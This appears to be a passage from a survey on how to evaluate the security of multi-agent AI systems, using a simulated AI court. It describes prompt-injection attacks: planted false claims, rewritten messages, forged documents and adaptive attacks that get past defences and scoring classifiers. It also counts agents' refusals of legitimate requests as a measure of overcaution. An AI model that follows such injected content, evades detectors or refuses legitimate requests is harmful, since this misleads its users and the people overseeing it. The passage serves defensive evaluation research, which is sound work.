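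Testing only the assembled system doesn't show whether a failure came from the interaction between agents. Researchers can check by giving the same task and attack to a single agent that does the whole job. Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found that this comparison was relevant to 21 of them, but only six of those 21 included it.

A comparison of single-agent and multi-agent systems has to change one thing at a time. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) compared a single-agent restaurant receptionist on CrewAI with a multi-agent stock adviser on AutoGen, and concluded that architecture mattered more than the choice of model. But the task, tools and framework changed along with the number of agents, so any of these could explain the difference.

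### From entry to harm

A single attack success rate also hides where an attack stopped. Suppose an outsider plants a false claim on a web page. To change the verdict, the prosecutor has to open the page, the clerk has to repeat the claim, and the judge has to rely on it:

$$P(\text{changed}) = P(\text{opened}) \times P(\text{repeated} \mid \text{opened}) \times P(\text{changed} \mid \text{repeated})$$

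Two invented courts can have the same overall rate for very different reasons:

| | Prosecutor opens the page | Clerk repeats the claim | Verdict changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 100% | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Court B | 15% | 100% | 80% | 12% |

Court A has a clerk that blocks most false claims. Court B is protected only because the prosecutor rarely finds the page, and an attacker who makes the page easier to find could raise the success rate to 80%. *From Monoliths to Swarms* therefore reports how often agents encountered the attack, and treats a run as inconclusive if they never encountered it and gave no warning.

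An evaluation also needs to measure whether the harm came about through the intended chain of events. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) counts all runs that end in the target harm, then separately counts those in which it came about that way. Without the second count, researchers might attribute a wrong verdict to an attack on the clerk when the judge would have reached that verdict anyway.

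Attack success rates aren't comparable if attackers get different numbers of attempts, even when success is defined identically. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing such rates to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They recommend defining the attacks, the attacker's resources and the meaning of success before calculating a rate.

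### Measuring trust and lost provenance

To measure how much an agent trusts different sources, researchers can send it exactly the same message as a user's request, a retrieved document and a peer's message. Everything else in the agent's context should stay the same. The difference between two sources is then

$$\text{trust gap} = P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{peer}) - P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{document})$$

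An evaluation needs to test instructions separately from factual claims, and to test each source of them separately. Across 18 models, Wang and Mannby found that models more easily misled by a forged document tended to be less easily misled by a peer's unsupported claim (rank correlation −0.76). Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the forged document and never accepted the peer's claim. Llama 3.1 8B accepted the forged document 8% of the time and the peer's claim 51% of the time.

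Provenance needs a measurement at every hop, meaning every time one agent passes text to another. Researchers can put a distinctive invented detail in each document, such as a warehouse number, so that they can follow the information even after an agent rewrites it. For each hop, they calculate

$$\text{provenance kept} = \frac{\text{details that still have their correct source after the hop}}{\text{details that had their correct source before it and survived}}$$

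If each hop keeps 90%, only 73% of the surviving details still have their correct source after three hops.

The same details show how far a false claim spreads, but a short run may end while the claim is still spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which follows attacks through agents' memories, therefore marks a run as incomplete if it ends soon after the attack reaches a new agent. Counting such runs as contained would make the system look safer than it is.

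### Measuring what the judge and the other agents do

An evaluation can test whether the judge is responding to the case or to its presentation by having two advocates argue a case and then swap sides. If the same advocate wins both times, the verdict followed the advocate. The share of cases where this happens complements Suttle and Lillis's persuadability measure.

For the second, researchers reverse only the order of the arguments and subtract the changes that a plain rerun produces:

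$$\text{order effect} = P(\text{changed} \mid \text{order reversed}) - P(\text{changed} \mid \text{plain rerun})$$

Several other measurements are simpler to define:

| Measurement | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Obedience to role rules | Trials in which the agent keeps a firm rule, divided by trials in which a peer asks it to break one |
| Refusal of legitimate requests | Legitimate peer requests that the agent refuses, divided by all legitimate peer requests |
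| Performance without an attack | Correct verdicts divided by clean trials |
| Harm | Average harm in attacked trials minus average harm in matching clean trials |
| Time to detection | Steps between the first message the attacker influenced and the first alarm |
| Correct attribution | Alarms that name the true source of the attack, divided by all alarms in attacked trials |

The role adherence score is an average, so it can hide one serious breach. Counting broken rules avoids this problem. The legitimate requests should include unusual ones, since routine requests might not reveal an overcautious agent.

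Harm is the hardest of these to put on one scale. An evaluation of an AI court could separately count wrong convictions, leaked records and documents wrongly struck out, and combine them only with weights that the court's developer chose in advance. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) first measures the size of an effect and then applies a stated threshold. For example, an attempt to mislead an agent about a figure counts as successful if the agent's answer comes within 10% of the attacker's target. Readers who prefer a different threshold can apply their own.

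An alarm is useful only if it comes before the damage, so researchers should also report how many attacks the system detects before an irreversible order. An average detection time calculated only from detected attacks would omit the worst cases, which are the attacks nobody noticed. When an attacker alters messages in transit, the system should attribute the attack to the channel, and blaming the clerk should count as an error.

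*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) records whether each stage of an attack happened before or after the defence's first alarm, and runs the same attacks without the defence. This separates attacks that the defence stopped from those that would have failed anyway.

Finally, the attacker has to know about the defence and have a chance to get around it. That benchmark allows one search of up to ten rounds for each combination of page and defence, with the caveat that a larger budget might produce more successes. An evaluation should therefore report the success rate at several budgets. The attacker should practise on one set of cases and be tested on another, without seeing the final scores.

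### One experiment on the court

These measurements could all come from one experiment on the simulated court. It would start with 200 cases about fictional events, so that no model could know the outcome from its training. Each case would have enough evidence to settle the correct verdict, although no single agent would necessarily see it all. Researchers would then vary three things:

| What varies | Settings |
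|---|---|
| Attacked role | Prosecutor; defendant; clerk; judge |
| Attacker's access | Plants text that the agent reads; rewrites messages to the agent; writes the agent's profile |
| What the agents see | Only what they see now; or the judge can also open filings, and everyone shares a list of rulings and concessions |

This gives 24 attacked conditions. Every case would go through the following steps:

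1. Run the case without an attack, with harmless text of the same length wherever the attacker would add text.
2. Repeat that clean trial, to find out how often the verdict changes by itself.
3. Run the attacked trials with the same models, evidence and settings.
4. Compare each attacked verdict with the first clean one, and record the other measurements from the log.

An evaluation must repeat trials without an attack, because verdicts can change even when no one interferes. When Wang and Mannby repeated measurements of the same fact, 13% of the pairs disagreed. If 10% of verdicts change between trials without an attack and 20% change under attack, the attack accounts for only about half of the changes in the attacked trials. The evaluation could also count success only on decisions the attacker could change, as the study of the trading firm did.

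### Why 200 cases

Telling a 10% rate of changed verdicts from a 20% rate takes about 200 independent trials in each condition. This assumes a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.1(1-0.1) + 0.2(1-0.2)\big]}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} = 196$$

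The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. TAMAS has 50 trials for each combination of model, attack and arrangement, which is enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of about 32%, but not from one of 20%. Wang and Mannby, with 40 trials per condition, similarly couldn't tell which of two defences was better when one left three wrong answers and the other left one.

The court experiment has 28 conditions, 24 of which include an attack. The other four are a clean condition and a repeat for each arrangement of what the agents see. Running each condition 200 times would take 5,600 trials. A search through a store of files cost Wang and Mannby about 28 cents, and a trial with four agents would probably cost more. At an assumed $2 per trial, the experiment would cost $11,200. Running it on three models, with no defence and with each of five defences, would multiply the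 cost by 18, to about $200,000.

If an evaluation compares each of the 24 attacks with the clean trials at a 5% significance level, about one comparison would appear significant by chance even if no attack worked. A strict correction for this raises the number of trials needed to about 385 per condition.

A team limited to 2,000 trials could test ten conditions. It could run the clean trials and their repeats, then attack only the clerk, with all three kinds of access and both arrangements of what the agents see. This is reasonable because the clerk handles every filing, but it would leave the other roles untested. Spreading the 2,000 trials over all 28 conditions would leave about 71 in each, too few to detect the difference reliably.

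Using the same cases in every condition can reduce the number needed. If 80% of the cases that change in the 10% condition also change in the 20% condition, about 110 cases are enough. Researchers can't get the same benefit by running a few cases many times, because runs of the same case tend to give the same result. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between runs, 200 trials made up of 20 cases run ten times each provide about as much information as 54 independent trials.

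### Using a model to score the results

Software can record some results without interpreting any text, such as the verdict, the orders that the harness carried out, or whether a protected name appeared in a public answer. Other measurements require judging meaning, such as whether a summary was misleading or whether an agent really accepted a false claim, and researchers usually give this work to another model.

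Using a model to score the verdicts is circular if that model shares the weaknesses under test. A filing that leads the court's judge to accept a false claim may lead the scoring model to accept it too, and the wrong verdict would then be recorded as correct. The evaluation would therefore be most likely to miss the most successful attacks.

Even without a shared weakness, scorers can make many mistakes. Kavathekar and colleagues compared their scoring model with human labels on 140 logs. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was 100% for prompt injections but 75% for contradicting agents, where scoring depends more on interpretation. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that models and people agreed less on borderline cases.

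*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested scorers on 596 human-labelled answers. Three general-purpose models were usually right when they reported a successful attack, but found only 6% to 65% of the real successes. Changing the scorer could change a reported success rate about tenfold. A specialised classifier found 97%, but an attacker with access to its internals made it miss 21 of 30 successes it had previously detected.

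Automatic scorers can also make attacks look too successful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people reviewed 6,642 outputs that one scorer had flagged as harmful and rated 5,205 of them harmless. Some attacks produce thousands of outputs and keep the one with the highest score, so they are likely to select outputs that the scorer wrongly rated as harmful.

Its authors propose multiplying the reported success rate by the scorer's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore the successes that the scorer missed. Dividing by recall, the share of real successes that the scorer finds, corrects for those:

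$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Researchers would need human labels from each condition to use this formula, because the scorer's precision falls when real successes are rare. A scorer that seems reliable in attacked trials could produce mostly false alarms in clean ones.

Scoring errors also increase the number of trials needed. Suppose a scorer detects 65% of the verdicts that the attack changed and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the attack changes 10% of verdicts in one condition and 20% in another, the measured rates will be 11% and 17%. Telling the two conditions apart then takes about 520 trials per condition instead of 200. Paying people to label some of the results may cost less than running the extra trials.

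In the court experiment, software should score everything it can. A model can score the rest, but people who don't know which trials involved an attack should also label a random sample from every condition, including trials the model marked as harmless. The scoring model should be different from the models in the court, and several scoring models would be better than one. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports disagreements between its scorers as a separate result and never shows the scores to the attacker. Different models may still make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace the human labels.

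### The limits of simulated cases

An experiment needs cases with known answers, which may make it unlike a real court. An attack's influence may be hard to see in clear cases. In close cases, such as Suttle and Lillis's split appeals, a changed verdict isn't necessarily wrong. The experiment should therefore include both kinds, measuring harm mainly in the clear cases and persuasion mainly in the close ones.

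The overall rate also depends on how many cases of each kind researchers include. If an attack changes 5% of clear cases and 35% of close ones, the overall rate is 20% in a test with equal numbers of each. In a court where nine cases in ten are clear, it would be 8%. Separate results for each kind of case are more useful than one average, because a court can weight them to match its own mix of cases.

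Simulations can also make attacks unrealistically obvious. One TAMAS test gives a news agent a tool called "poison_gathered_data", a name a real attacker would be unlikely to choose. A model that refuses to use it has shown only that it can recognise an openly harmful tool, so obvious attacks may make careful models look safer than they are.

Real systems also change while they run. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 had a fixed set of agents and the other two allowed only limited additions. The court experiment has the same limitation. It could compare two ways of dividing information among the four agents, but it couldn't show what would happen if a party brought in an untested agent.
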